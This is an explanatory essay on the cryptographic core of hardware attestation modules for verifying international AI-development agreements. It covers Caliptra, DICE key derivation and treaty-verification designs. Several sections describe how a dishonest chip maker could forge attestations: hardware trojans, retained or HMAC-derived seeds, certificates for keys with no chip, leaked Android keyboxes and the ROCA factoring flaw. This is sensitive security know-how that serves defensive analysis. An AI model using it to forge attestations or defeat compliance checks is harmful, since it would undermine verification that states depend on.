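# The irreducible cryptographic core of hardware attestation modules

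## What is hardware attestation, and why does the maker matter?

Hardware attestation gives a remote party evidence of what a device is and what state it is in. A small security chip, or a block inside a larger chip, measures the device and signs the result with a secret key that should exist only inside the chip. Companies use attestation to check a laptop before it joins their network, or a rented cloud server before they load confidential data onto it. Since at least 2023, AI governance researchers have wanted to use it for the harder job of verifying agreements between rival states to limit how they develop advanced AI. Signed records from AI accelerators, the chips that train the models, could let each state check the other's compliance without reading its code.

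The attestation module is the chip, or part of a chip, that does the signing. The host is the party whose building houses the module and whose conduct is in question. The verifier checks the module's signatures, usually from far away. The maker is whoever designs, fabricates or provisions the module. Provisioning is the step in which the chip gets its secret and someone certifies the matching public key. In commerce, the host and verifier usually assume the maker is honest. Two states that distrust each other may both distrust the maker too, in which case it matters a great deal how much of the module they have to take on trust, and how small that part can be.

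### Hashes, keys, signatures and certificates

A hash function condenses a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a digest. Changing one bit of the file gives a completely different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same digest. A 48-byte digest can therefore identify gigabytes of software.

A key pair consists of two mathematically linked values. The owner keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who wants it. Working out the private key from the public one should be infeasible.

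A digital signature combines the two ideas. The signer feeds the private key and a digest of the message into a signing algorithm, which outputs the signature. NIST, the US standards agency, writes that "Anyone can verify the signature by employing the signatory's public key", but only the holder of the private key can produce one. *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (Chen, Moody and colleagues, 2023) lists three uses for signatures, which are detecting later changes to the data, identifying the signer, and giving the recipient evidence to show a third party. The third use matters a lot between states, because a verifier who finds a violation will want to convince others of it.

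A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular owner. To check a certificate, you need the public key of whoever signed it, and that key may come with its own certificate. The chain must end at a root key that the checker decided in advance to trust.

### One attestation from start to finish

The usual reference for the exchange is an Internet Engineering Task Force document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*. In its simplest form it runs like this:

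1. The verifier picks a fresh, unpredictable value *c*, the challenge, and sends it to the module.
2. The module collects a measurement *m* of the device, typically a set of digests. Read-only code that runs first hashes the bootloader before starting it, the bootloader hashes the operating system kernel, and so on upwards.
3. The module signs measurement and challenge together with its private attestation key *sk*, giving σ = Sign(*sk*, *m* ‖ *c*), and returns *m* and σ.
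4. The verifier checks σ with the module's public key and follows the certificate chain from that key to a root it trusts. It also confirms that *c* is the value it sent, and compares *m* with reference digests of approved software.

The challenge stops the host from replaying an old attestation, because an old attestation contains an old challenge. But the challenge shows only that the signature is recent. The module may have taken the measurement at start-up, hours before it signed, so the verifier has to rely on the module to keep the measurement current.

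NVIDIA already gives each attesting component in its AI servers its own private key. The components sign with ECDSA, a widely used signature scheme based on elliptic curves, and every certificate chain ends at NVIDIA's own certificate authority. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), the scheme in the H100 accelerator relies on keys fused onto the chip at manufacture.

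The verifier's confidence ultimately rests on the maker. A valid signature shows that somebody holding *sk* signed *m* and *c*, but not that the signer is an unmodified chip, that no copy of the key exists elsewhere, or that the measuring code measured what it should have. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that nothing beneath the first layer of code can measure it, so somebody, normally the manufacturer, has to vouch for it. Such components are called "roots of trust". A verifier can limit its risk by storing the public keys of particular devices instead of accepting every chip that carries the maker's certificate. It still needs either the maker's assurance or its own security analysis of the device when it records those keys, and it depends on the circuit from then on.

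### The AI setting

Attestation is one of several tools for checking compliance with an AI agreement. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for such agreements and found that four included on-chip verification mechanisms and seven included on-site inspectors. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six largely independent layers of verification, three of them technical and three that depend on people (whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work). They judge that security features inside the AI chip give the clearest view of what the chip is doing but also face the most severe security problems, including untrusted suppliers.

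*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes getting that clear view from hardware that rivals could both accept, called a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. It assumes that the states concerned will probably never find a third party they all trust to inspect their data centres, so a device has to do it. A second, smaller processor, the "guarantee processor", sits between the AI chip and everything outside it, in an enclosure that senses tampering. It has access to the data and instructions going in and out. It can check a claim such as "this model took fewer than X operations to train" and sign the result with its private key, without revealing the exact number or anything else about the model. In this design, the attestation module is the cryptographic part of the guarantee processor.

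Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, list what the guarantee processor ideally needs. Several items are cryptographic:

- It needs a secure random number generator. Among other uses, each processor generates random session keys to encrypt its links with the others in a cluster.
- It needs public-key cryptography, to sign certificates about which guarantees the host has met and to check that software updates are authentic. This should ideally be quantum-secure, because a large enough quantum computer could compute the private key behind an ECDSA signature from the public key.
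- It has to run these algorithms without revealing secrets through their timing or power use.
- Third parties who may not trust the designers or manufacturers must be able to audit it.

The list also includes a reliable clock, resistance to cyber and physical attack, and an update process that only the authorised parties can use. Petrie and Aarne would also like the guarantee processor to be fast enough to re-check the work of one of the 192 computing units on an NVIDIA Blackwell chip, which takes roughly 1/192 of that chip's computing power. They argue that a dedicated processor is still much easier to audit than a whole accelerator, since it can be smaller and simpler and its designers can publish the design without giving away trade secrets. That seems right, but a processor of that size is a lot of circuitry for two hostile states to agree on. A much smaller block that holds the key and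 signs would be easier to agree on.

None of this is ready for a treaty. Ansari graded 20 hardware mechanisms for governing AI and placed flexHEG among those that still require research and development. Ansari rated building on commercial attestation as a near-term engineering task, but found that a version that resists a state with physical access to the chip still needs research.

### Trojans, and where they enter

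A trojan is a deliberate, hidden change to a chip's design or fabrication that weakens or bypasses its security without stopping the chip from working. A chip with a well-made trojan still produces valid signatures and passes ordinary factory tests, and only people who know about the weakness can exploit it.

Most chip buyers can ignore the possibility that a supplier has planted a vulnerability, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that states checking each other cannot, because the adversary may be among the most capable in the world. For a data centre that rivals could both trust, the report calls for confidence that none of the many companies in the supply chain has done this, but says it is unclear what would provide that confidence.

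In a design-stage attack, someone writes the weakness into the circuit description, so all the chips contain it even though they match the published design. Baker and colleagues point out that hardware security research often assumes a dishonest manufacturer but an honest designer. If the designer may also be dishonest, reviewers must check the design as well as whether the finished chip matches it. The designer usually also has the authority to sign firmware updates, and could use it to compromise chips after delivery.

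Publishing the design helps, but Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, doubt that it is enough, since a subtle flaw can be hard to spot even in an open design. They cite the long-running speculation that the US National Security Agency weakened two published cryptographic standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. They favour having the parties that distrust each other design the module together and justify each choice to one another. This makes sabotage harder, but it also lets a potential saboteur take part in the design. Aarne and Petrie worry that a state that expects to host the modules could, for instance, steer the enclosure towards a design that is vulnerable to one particular laser attack.

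Even if the design is clean, the factory or someone working inside it could add or alter circuitry during fabrication. The tampering can affect a whole production line or just a batch meant for one customer.

Provisioning is a third point of attack, and it requires no change to the circuit. Whoever loads the device secret, the random value from which the chip derives its keys, can keep a copy or load a value that only looks random. Inspecting the chip under a microscope will not reveal either. The effect is the same as that of a trojan in the silicon, and Birkholz and colleagues warn that an attacker who compromises this step can forge attestations.

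### Who gains

How useful a trojan is depends on whose side the maker is on. If the maker works with the host, a copy of the attestation key lets the host sign anything, so a data centre can run a forbidden training job while the verifier receives valid attestations for a permitted one. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), an early proposal for verifying limits on AI training through logs kept on the chip, raised this worry and described two routes. One is to steal the chip's keys to fake its logs, and the other is to attack the supply chain so that a state can switch off or spoof the logging undetected.

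A maker who works with the verifier can use the same key to sign a record of a training run that never happened. The verifier can then show the record, with its valid signature, to the other parties to the treaty as proof of a violation. A module placed like the guarantee processor also has access to the host's models and data, and hidden circuitry could leak them. Baker and colleagues note that a monitoring device might have hidden functions for sabotage as well as espionage.

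A maker from a third country can do any of this, for its own purposes or for any state that pays it, threatens it or places an agent in its factory.

| Maker's position | What a trojan offers | Who loses |
|---|---|---|
| Allied with the host | False evidence of compliance | Verifier |
| Allied with the verifier | False evidence of violations; theft of the host's models and data; sabotage of its chips | Host |
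| Third party | Any of the above | Either state, or both |

An agreement between two states would probably bind both, so each would be the host in its own data centres and the verifier of the other's. NVIDIA, an American company, designs most of the AI accelerators in use today, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. If an American company supplied the modules for a treaty between the United States and China, China would worry both that American data centres could falsely report compliance and that modules in its own could leak information.

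Suspicion of a trojan can also do damage, even if the trojan is never used or doesn't exist. A signature persuades third parties only as long as the signer cannot plausibly disown it. Once people believe that the maker might hold a copy of the key, a host caught in a real violation can claim the evidence was forged, and an innocent host cannot prove that a forged attestation is fake.

### Two demands on one module

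The verifier needs signatures that only the module can produce. The host needs a module that cannot send out anything beyond the agreed statements. The design goals in Petrie and Aarne make nearly the same distinction. One goal excludes backdoors for secret surveillance or control, which is the host's concern. Another excludes intentional flaws that would let insiders bypass the guarantees, which is the verifier's concern.

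Baker and colleagues describe how the host and the verifier could each protect themselves when monitoring devices are attached to AI chips. The host would insist on simple, open designs that are identical for all parties, scan the devices, watch their manufacture and assembly, and limit what they may transmit and how much. The verifier would rely on its own vetting, on suppliers it trusts, and on tamper-evident enclosures that inspectors open at random.

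The verifier and the host may each distrust the supplier that the other trusts. Aarne and Petrie consider letting each bloc build the protective hardware for the other bloc's chips, which would give each a strong reason to build it well. They think this could work for the enclosure but probably not for the guarantee processor, because one bloc could plant flaws there that restrict the other's chips in unexpected ways. One of their alternatives is a pair of processors, one from each bloc, whose outputs must match.

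The two kinds of failure also differ in how far anyone can repair them. The verifier can revoke a stolen attestation key and stop accepting its signatures, but only after it learns of the theft, and revocation does not undo the violations that the forgeries covered up. A host whose model has leaked cannot get it back. However, the host has the module in its own building and can watch every wire that leaves it, while the verifier sees only what arrives at the far end. The verifier therefore depends more heavily on what happens inside the chip, and the host has at least some chance of monitoring and restricting the module from outside. The host still cannot block the signatures, because the module is there to send them.

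## Which functions must stay inside the chip?

An attestation module does about ten jobs, and a maker would normally put all of them in one block of silicon. States that distrust the maker have one less thing to inspect for each job that moves elsewhere. A job can move unless another party doing it would learn the attestation key or could choose it, in which case it must stay inside the chip.

"Choose" includes partial control. An outsider who could limit the key to a million known candidates could compute the public key for each one and see which matches the module's. If an outsider could give two modules the same key, they could take one apart to extract the key and then impersonate the other.

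*A Minimalist Approach to Remote Attestation* (Francillon, Nguyen and colleagues) defines an attestation as the output of an algorithm Attest(*k*, *s*), where *k* is a key and *s* is the state of the device, including the challenge. The key is the only secret the device holds, so anyone who has it can compute a valid attestation for any state. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (Bellemare, 2024) sets the matching goal that no party should know a secure processor's root secret before, during or after its creation.

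A function can move outside the chip only if the verifier or the module can detect when it goes wrong.

### What can leave

Caliptra is a useful example because its circuit description and firmware are public. Microsoft, AMD, Google and Nvidia founded the project in 2022 to provide a common root of trust for data-centre chips, including AI accelerators. The CHIPS Alliance, an industry consortium, hosts it.

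**Signature verification** needs only public information, so the verifier can do it outside the module. But the module must check the signatures on firmware updates itself. Here it is not quite enough to ask whether a function exposes the key, because an outsider who did the check would not see the key but could let in hostile firmware that uses it.

**Certificate storage.** Certificates are public too. Under CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* specification, the maker issues a certificate for each chip's long-term identity key, but Caliptra never reads it. The specification recommends that the surrounding chip store the certificate's signature in fuses (write-once memory cells) and rebuild the rest from a template. If the host tampers with a certificate, that certificate fails the verifier's check.

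Logs can be very large, but the host can store them on its own disks because the module only has to keep a running digest. When an event *m* occurs, the module replaces the old digest *r* with H(*r* ‖ *m*), where H is the hash function. The verifier later gets the log from the host, recomputes the digest from the beginning and compares it with the signed value of *r*. If the host has deleted, edited or reordered an entry, the values won't match. The log therefore "does not need to be kept secure", as CHIPS Alliance writes. Caliptra has 32 registers of 384 bits for such digests, about 1.5 kilobytes in total regardless of log length.

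The running digest also reflects firmware the chip ran earlier. If a chip runs firmware A, then a flawed version B, then C without restarting, a snapshot shows only C, but the digest depends on all three. The host can still destroy the log, so an agreement would have to treat a missing log as a violation.

**Data analysis.** Deciding whether a log shows a permitted training run requires the log and the rules, but not the key. The verifier can do it if the host is willing to share the log. If not, a separate processor like the one in flexHEG can do the analysis and pass only the answer to the core for signing. The key is safe either way, but if the separate processor does the analysis, both states have to trust it to give the right answer.

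**Firmware loading.** Caliptra receives its firmware from outside at every cold start. Code in read-only memory compares the maker's public keys with a digest in the fuses, verifies one signature from the maker and another from the chip's owner, and normally refuses versions older than a counter in the fuses allows. It also uses the firmware's digest in deriving the next signing key, so altered firmware gets a different key and a certificate that records the alteration. These checks must happen inside the chip, but the firmware can be stored and delivered from outside. In a treaty module, the two signatures could come from the two states, so that neither could install new firmware alone.

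**Hashing.** Anyone can hash public data such as a software image, and the verifier can repeat the calculation. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Hardware Specification* proposes no power-analysis protection for the hash engines, on the grounds that hashing needs no secret key. But modules also use hashing to derive keys from the device secret, and that must happen inside the chip. The core should also hash the final message itself before signing it. If it signed any digest it received, the host could get a signature on any measurement and any challenge it chose.

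### Randomness can partly leave

A module needs unpredictable bits at least once, when it creates its device secret. An outsider who supplies all of those bits knows the key, but one who supplies only some of them does not necessarily know it.

Suppose the chip's noise circuit produces a string *a*, an outsider supplies a string *b* of the same length, and the module uses *s* = *a* ⊕ *b*. The operation ⊕, called XOR, sets each bit of *s* to 1 where *a* and *b* differ and to 0 where they match. If *a* is uniformly random and the outsider knows nothing about it, every value of *s* is equally likely whatever *b* the outsider picks. Likewise, if the maker has rigged the noise circuit so that *a* is predictable, the maker still cannot predict *s* as long as *b* is random and the maker never learns it.

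This fails if one contributor sees the other's string *b* before choosing its own string *a*, because it can then supply *a* = *t* ⊕ *b* to force the result to a target *t*. A trojan in the chip may be in this position, since it can receive *b* before it has to produce *a*. Joint protocols deal with this by making each contributor commit to a value before it sees the others.

How the module combines the strings also matters. Hill (2026), in *Get entropy bitstring Restrictions*, notes that NIST's approved generators mostly process outside input cryptographically, but that one variant XORs it directly into the internal state, which seems to give some attackers more influence. Hashing the strings together is probably safer.

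Caliptra lets the maker take the seed of the device secret from the internal generator, an external machine, or a combination of the two. The random number generator can XOR outside data into its own seed. It also has a setting that replaces the seed entirely with outside data, and a treaty module would have to omit that setting.

Caliptra's published design does not include the noise circuit, which the company that builds Caliptra into a chip supplies. The company can also leave out Caliptra's generator and feed in random numbers from elsewhere on the chip. The specification also excludes analogue circuits and the work of fitting the design to a factory's process. The open review therefore does not cover the physical origin of the secret, which is probably the part that rival states would most want to examine.

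### What has to stay

Key generation must stay inside the chip. It takes the device secret as input and outputs the private key, so whoever performs it knows both.

Signing has to stay inside too, because it uses the private key. ECDSA also uses a secret nonce for each signature. Anyone who learns the nonce can compute the private key from the signature, so the chip has to generate the nonce inside too. Caliptra derives the nonce from the private key and the message, so it doesn't need fresh randomness for each signature. Threshold protocols can divide signing among several parties so that none of them has the whole key. Each share of the key then needs its own safe place, and the test applies to the shares.

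Every attestation module needs some secret of a few hundred bits that exists only in its chip. The module can encrypt its other secrets and keep the ciphertext anywhere, but it needs somewhere to keep the decryption key. Caliptra stores the seed of its device secret in fuses in encrypted form, and the key that decrypts it is built into the circuit and shared by a whole class of chips. CHIPS Alliance warns designers to treat any such shared key as low-value, because an attacker can extract it by destroying one chip, and nobody will notice the loss. A physically unclonable function would regenerate the chip's secret at each start instead of storing it, though it has weaknesses of its own.

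### How much of Caliptra has to stay

*Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025), a post for Microsoft, puts the complete subsystem at 1,640,145 logic gates. About 1.02 million of them (62%) are in the cryptographic accelerators, the key vault and the key mover. The rest are in processors, interfaces to the surrounding chip and circuits for recovering from corrupted firmware.

| Caliptra block | Must it stay inside? | Reason |
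|---|---|---|
| Key vault | Yes | Holds secrets where software cannot read them |
| Signature engines (ECDSA and ML-DSA, which is designed to resist quantum computers) | Yes, for key generation and signing | Both use the private key; verification does not |
| HMAC engine (hashing with a key) | Yes | Derives keys from the device secret |
| Engine that decrypts the fuses | Yes, if the fuses hold an encrypted secret | Its output is the secret |
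| Random number generator | Partly | Outsiders may contribute but must not know the result |
| Hash engines | Only for secret inputs | Anyone can hash public data |
| AES and ML-KEM engines | No | They encrypt data and exchange keys, which attestation does not require |
| Processors | Not for the sake of secrecy | They use keys in the vault without reading them, but can request signatures |
| Interfaces and recovery circuits | No | They carry public data and firmware |

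The 62% is not the size of an irreducible core. It includes the AES and ML-KEM engines, two complete signature schemes where one might do, and the key mover, which an attestation key that never leaves the core shouldn't need. But it counts only logic gates, so it excludes the memory blocks, and Bryankel does not specify which share includes the random number generator.

Some blocks are there only for speed. Caliptra's SHA-512 engine hashes a kilobyte in 840 clock cycles, compared with 147,002 in software. At 400 MHz, the software would finish in under 0.4 milliseconds, which is fast enough for a module that signs once a minute. A core designed for inspection could omit the engine, as long as it kept a processor to run the software.

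### Designs without an ordinary signing key

Several other designs seem to need even less inside the chip. Each of them removes something real, but adds trust somewhere else.

#### A shared key

The module and the verifier could share a secret key and use a message authentication code, a short tag that only someone with the key can compute. The module would then need no signature engine or public-key certificates, and most of the computation would be hashing. Francillon and colleagues argue that such a code is as secure as a signature for the verifier. The only potential advantage they see in signatures is that third parties can check them.

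Between rival states, the main advantage of public-key signatures is that a verifier can use them as evidence to convince third parties. A shared key doesn't allow this, because the verifier could have forged any evidence it presents. In *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, a report for the US weapons laboratory Sandia, Draelos recommended public-key authentication for agreements with many parties.

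*How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (1988), an earlier Sandia paper, describes a scheme that keeps secret keys but uses more than one. It chains two or more private authentication channels, so that each party only has to trust the part it contributed. Nobody can forge the data undetected unless all the parties collude, and the scheme can also convince third parties. For attestation, this would probably mean two cores, one from each state, that both authenticate every message, like the paired processors Aarne and Petrie consider. The states would no longer need a single core they both trust. But each would have to accept the other's core in its own data centres, and attestations can stop if either core fails or withholds its authentication.

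#### A seed loaded once

NIST's 2025 guidance allows a random number generator with no noise source of its own. A separate machine loads a seed once, over a physically secure channel, and a fixed algorithm derives every later value from it. For 256-bit security, the seed is 384 bits long. This design removes the noise circuit, which is hard to inspect, but anyone with a copy of the seed can recompute the attestation key. NIST forbids any other use of the seed but says testing laboratories may be unable to check this.

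The design fails the test if only one party loads the seed, because that party has effectively chosen the key. It is much more attractive if each state loads its own seed and the core hashes the two together. The result is secret as long as one seed is, so the noise circuit could be removed. Anyone who knows both seeds can also predict exactly what the core will do, so inspectors could load known seeds into a random sample of modules and check that each produces the expected public key. They can't do this with a module that generates its own randomness. The states would still have to make sure that nobody reads a seed during loading and that the core does not leak it later.

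#### A list of one-time keys

The module could carry a long list of keys, use each for one attestation and then erase it. Someone who stole the module would find only unused keys, so they could not forge attestations for past dates. The module would also not need to derive keys.

A list of keys, one for each attestation, takes up space, and all of it has to stay secret. One attestation a minute for five years requires about 2.6 million keys, or 84 megabytes at 32 bytes each. Whoever wrote the list may still have a copy. If the keys are for authentication codes, the verifier also needs a copy and can use it to forge attestations.

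*Real time video authentication using double ratchet algorithm* proposes updating the key with every message in remote treaty monitoring, instead of storing a list of keys, so that one stolen key does not expose earlier or later messages. This saves storage but puts key derivation back inside the module. The two ends establish the first key through an exchange that requires secret randomness at each end.

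#### A physical object in place of a key

Tobisch, Philippe and colleagues built a monitoring system with no digital key (*Remote inspection of adversary-controlled environments*, 2023). They put 20 rotating mirrors and two antennas in a steel container with some empty metal drums. The challenge is a set of mirror angles, and the response is the strength of the radio signal between the antennas at 100 frequencies. Each mirror has 200 positions, so there are about 10⁴⁶ possible challenges.

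During a single visit, the inspector installs the equipment, seals the room and records the responses to a secret list of random challenges. The inspector later sends these challenges remotely, using each only once, and the host must quickly return a response that closely matches the recorded one. Moving one drum by about a millimetre produced a detectable mismatch. The main digital threat is a machine learning model that predicts the responses. Tobisch and colleagues estimate that training a model good enough to defeat a setup with 20 mirrors would require about 11 million measurements, taken continuously over eight weeks.

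The system needs no signing key or tamper-resistant sensors at the site, but it does need an on-site visit, strict time limits and a secret list. Because the list gives the inspector the correct responses in advance, a record of the exchange proves nothing to a third party, as with a shared key. The system also establishes less than attestation does, because a good match shows only that the contents of a room have not moved, not what software ran there. Tobisch and colleagues name data centres as a possible application, but a working data centre would probably be difficult because staff regularly replace machines.

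*A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections* applies the same idea to the measuring device. The inspector makes the detectors, privately records how each responds to laser beams from various positions and angles, and brings them to the host's site. The host can pick some at random and take them apart. Relying on samples to check a rival's hardware is easier to accept for a simple detector than for a chip with a million gates.

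### False measurements

Even a perfect core can sign something false. Francillon and colleagues distinguish two kinds of attack. In one, the attacker computes a valid attestation without using the genuine code, typically because the key has leaked. In the other, the genuine code runs correctly, but the result doesn't reflect the device's real state.

Their example of the second is malware that moves during attestation. The attestation code hashes memory from start to finish, and the malware sits near the end. Partway through, the malware interrupts the code, copies itself to a region already hashed, and restores the original contents of the region it left. The attestation is valid even though the malware is still in memory, and nobody has touched the key.

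Francillon and colleagues consider five properties necessary. Only the attestation code may access the key, the code must leak nothing about the key, and nobody may alter the code, interrupt it, or start it partway through. The last two properties mainly guard against false measurements, and the irreducibility test would miss both. It would also miss the registers that hold Caliptra's running digests, which contain nothing secret but would let the host erase its own history if it could write to them.

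Caliptra can also receive false measurements from outside. It measures its own firmware, but the surrounding chip measures most other code and sends Caliptra the results. CHIPS Alliance's threat table lists manipulated measurements from the surrounding chip but leaves the countermeasure blank. In an AI accelerator, the measurement might be a count of arithmetic operations. If a trojan makes the counter skip half of them, the core will sign the wrong number.

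The states could authenticate the sensors too. Benz, Tolk and Tanner (2014) describe a "Red Box" for monitoring nuclear warheads that can verify that data came from authentic equipment before signing it. This check stops the host from swapping in a fake sensor or changing the data in transit, but it does not help if the genuine sensor is rigged. If the sensor proves its identity with a key, that key also needs protection. The 1988 Sandia scheme avoids the problem by assuming that the data acquisition system works.

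The circuits that take the measurements therefore need inspection as well. Inspectors can test them by running a known job on the accelerator and checking whether the count is right, although there is no such test for a copied key. A correct count is not proof, because a trojan could behave correctly until it receives a trigger.

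## Who else could know the chip's key?

Copying a key leaves no mark on the chip, so a state that wants to rule out a copy has to examine how the chip got its key. Makers use several methods, which differ in who could learn the key in the process.

### Injected keys and keys made on the chip

With injection, a machine in the factory generates the secret and writes it into the chip. OpenTitan's *Device Attestation*, part of the documentation for an open-source security chip, allows injection because a dedicated key-handling appliance can produce good secrets much faster than the chip can. Flashbots' *ZTEE*, an essay from a blockchain research company on trusting chip supply chains, describes injection as common practice but rejects it because whoever generates the key can keep a copy.

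Alternatively, the chip can draw random bits from its own noise circuit, store them, and export only the public key for the factory to certify. Lebedev, Hogan and Devadas (2018), in *Secure Boot and Remote Attestation in the Sanctum Processor*, consider an "honest but curious" manufacturer, who builds the chip to specification but tries to learn its secrets. A key made on the chip is safe from this manufacturer, who can neither give several chips the same key nor compromise a key later. But Lebedev and colleagues still rely on the manufacturer to leave out backdoors and endorse the right start-up code. Bellemare instead treats the manufacturer as an adversary who may depart from the design, which is closer to the position of two hostile states.

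*A Taxonomy of operational security considerations for manufacturer installed keys* (Richardson, 2024) also describes a hybrid, in which the chip and the factory "co-generate" the key. The silicon vendor and the factory share a secret beforehand, and the chip and the factory each use a common algorithm to derive the same key from it. Nobody has to transfer the key, but by design it can exist outside the chip.

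### How one secret becomes many keys

Many security chips never sign attestations with a key taken straight from the fuses. They follow DICE, the Device Identifier Composition Engine, a scheme for deriving a chain of keys from one device secret. The central step, in Trusted Computing Group's *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024), combines the device secret with a digest of the first code the chip measures:

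CDI = KDF(device secret, H(first code))

KDF is a key derivation function, which is practically impossible to run backwards. The result is called the compound device identifier, or CDI. The Android Open Source Project explains that read-only code reads the device secret from the fuses at start-up, then shuts off access to it until the next start. An attacker who takes over later firmware can obtain that layer's keys but not the device secret.

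DICE relies on a device secret that must still be injected or generated on the chip. It determines how much someone who has that secret can compute.

Caliptra is a good place to see this, because CHIPS Alliance (2024) publishes the whole derivation. The fuses hold a 512-bit seed from the factory and 256 bits of "field entropy", random data that the chip's owner can add after delivery. According to the CHIPS Alliance specification for the read-only code, a cold start then runs as follows:

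1. A decryption engine uses the obfuscation key, which is part of the hardware, to turn the seed into the device secret *U* and the field entropy into a value *F*. The hardware then erases the obfuscation key and its working copies of the fuse values.
2. The read-only code computes *C*₁ = KDF(*U*, "idevid_cdi") and erases *U*. The text in quotation marks is a fixed label that keeps this output separate from others.
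3. From *C*₁ it derives the factory identity key pair (*sk*₁, *pk*₁), the long-term identity that the maker certified. It does this once for ECDSA and once for ML-DSA.
4. It mixes in the owner's contribution with HMAC, the keyed hash, computing *C*₂ = HMAC(HMAC(*C*₁, "ldevid_cdi"), *F*). From *C*₂ it derives a local identity key pair (*sk*₂, *pk*₂).
5. It signs a certificate for *pk*₂ with *sk*₁, then erases *sk*₁.
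6. It mixes a digest of the first firmware and the chip's security state into *C*₂, derives a third key pair, and certifies it with *sk*₂. That firmware does the same for the next layer, whose keys vouch for the ones that finally sign attestations.

Apart from *U* and *F*, all the inputs are public or easy for the maker to find out. The labels are in published code, and verifiers need the firmware digests for comparison. So anyone with *U* and *F* can compute the entire chain on a laptop, even for firmware the chip has never run. Field entropy is optional, and if the owner leaves its fuses blank, *F* depends only on the obfuscation key.

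A class of chips can share that key, in which case anyone who has a copy of the seed and knows the design can compute *U*. CHIPS Alliance prefers that each chip have a unique key that comes from a physically unclonable function. A copy of the seed is then useless by itself.

OpenTitan has a similar pair of identities. The chip's Creator Identity dates from manufacture, and the maker normally certifies it. Its Owner Identity dates from the transfer to an owner, and the Creator Identity certifies it. The main difference is in the owner's secret, which a Caliptra owner supplies by programming field entropy into write-once fuses, whereas OpenTitan draws a new random secret at every transfer, using maker-signed code. OpenTitan also derives the Creator key only when the certificate chain needs updating, while Caliptra derives its factory key at every cold start. In both designs the factory key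 certifies the owner's key, so anyone with a copy of the factory key can certify a false owner key.

### Three ways to cheat at provisioning

A dishonest maker has three main options, given here from the most laborious to the least.

#### Keeping a copy

A factory that injects secrets into chips can keep a copy just by saving what it writes. The seeds for a million Caliptra chips, at 64 bytes each, take up 64 megabytes. The hard part is keeping the list hidden and getting it to whoever will forge attestations.

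Generating the seed on the chip makes it harder to copy, but not impossible. When Caliptra generates its own seed, its read-only code sends the 512-bit seed across the chip to a fuse controller, at an address chosen by the company integrating Caliptra. Hidden circuitry along that path could record the seed. CHIPS Alliance advises makers to ask whether anything involved in loading the seed could put the same seed into several chips, or use the obfuscation key to reveal the device secret.

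Copied phone attestation keys are already in circulation. A-SIT Plus' *Leaked Keyboxes* describes how some Android manufacturers failed to protect keyboxes, the files that carry attestation keys into a phone's secure hardware. These files are normally encrypted for one phone, but test tools also accept unencrypted ones. If a manufacturer uses unencrypted files in production, people can extract them and load them into other phones. The resulting attestations look valid until Google revokes the key. Because large batches of Android phones share a key to keep it from identifying individual users, revoking one key can also shut out many legitimate phones.

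Google responded by taking private keys out of the factory. Under a scheme it announced on the Android Developers Blog (2022), the factory reads out only each phone's public key, and the phone later gets short-lived certificates over the air. The scheme was optional in Android 12 and, according to A-SIT Plus, became mandatory in Android 15. The factory no longer has a list of private keys to lose, but Google still decides which public keys get a certificate.

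Treaty verifiers probably can't count on catching copied keys the way Google does. Google notices when many people use the same key, so traded keyboxes often don't last long: only days or a couple of weeks, according to community reports that A-SIT Plus cites. A state would have strong reasons not to share its copy, and would use it rarely and from the building where the real chip sits.

#### Recomputing the secret

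The maker can avoid keeping a list by choosing one master key *M* and giving the chip with serial number *i* the seed HMAC(*M*, *i*). The seeds are all different and pass any statistical test for randomness. An inspector who didn't know *M* would find nothing wrong, even after reading the seeds out of dismantled chips. Richardson's co-generated keys work in much the same way, except that the maker does it openly.

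The forger needs only the chip's serial number and *M*, which is short enough to memorise. Caliptra includes the serial number in the certificates it generates, so the forger could work out from any attestation which key to compute. The maker can also fix *M* before production starts, so nothing secret has to leave the factory.

#### Certifying a key that has no chip

The easiest attack does not involve the chip. Someone generates a key pair (*sk*′, *pk*′) on an ordinary server, and the maker's certificate authority signs a certificate stating that *pk*′ belongs to a genuine module. The server can then answer any challenge with any measurement its operator chooses.

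This attack works even if every chip is flawless. The verifier sees only a certificate chain and a signature, and a server with a certified key can supply both. Even if the states examined every transistor in every module and confirmed that no secret had ever leaked, the forged attestations would still be valid, because none of those modules were used to make them.

The certificate authority can also sign a false certificate for a new key at any time, even years after the chips were delivered. This takes one signature, so a government could order it, or a thief with the authority's private key could do it alone. If the maker is on the verifier's side, it can put the serial number of one of the host's chips in the false certificate and use the new key to sign false evidence of a violation.

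CHIPS Alliance considers a related attack in which an impostor on the production line submits its own certificate request in place of the chip's. From version 2.0, Caliptra protects the integrity of these requests with an authentication code that the chip computes using a secret key. A certificate authority can check the code and reject the impostor's request, but a dishonest authority can skip the check.

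### When key generation itself fails

In all three attacks, somebody inside the supply chain abuses a privileged position. But in 2017, researchers found a flaw, which became known as ROCA, that let outsiders work out RSA keys made inside security chips from Infineon, a large German manufacturer.

An RSA public key contains a number *N* = *pq*, where *p* and *q* are large secret primes. Anyone who can factor *N* can compute the private key. Infineon's library built its primes to a pattern, *p* = *kM* + (65537^*a* mod *M*), where *M* is the product of many small primes. Only *k* and *a* varied from key to key, and *k* was small because *M* is nearly as large as *p*. This left far fewer possible primes than there should have been. Nemec, Sys and colleagues (2017), in *The Return of Coppersmith's Attack*, adapted a known factoring method to search those primes.

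The attack needs nothing but the public key. CRoCS's *Public disclosure*, from the Czech research group that led the work, gives the worst-case cost on rented Amazon servers:

| RSA key length | Worst-case computing time, one processor core | Worst-case cost in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| 1024 bits | Under 3 months | $76 |
| 2048 bits | Under 100 years | About $40,000 |

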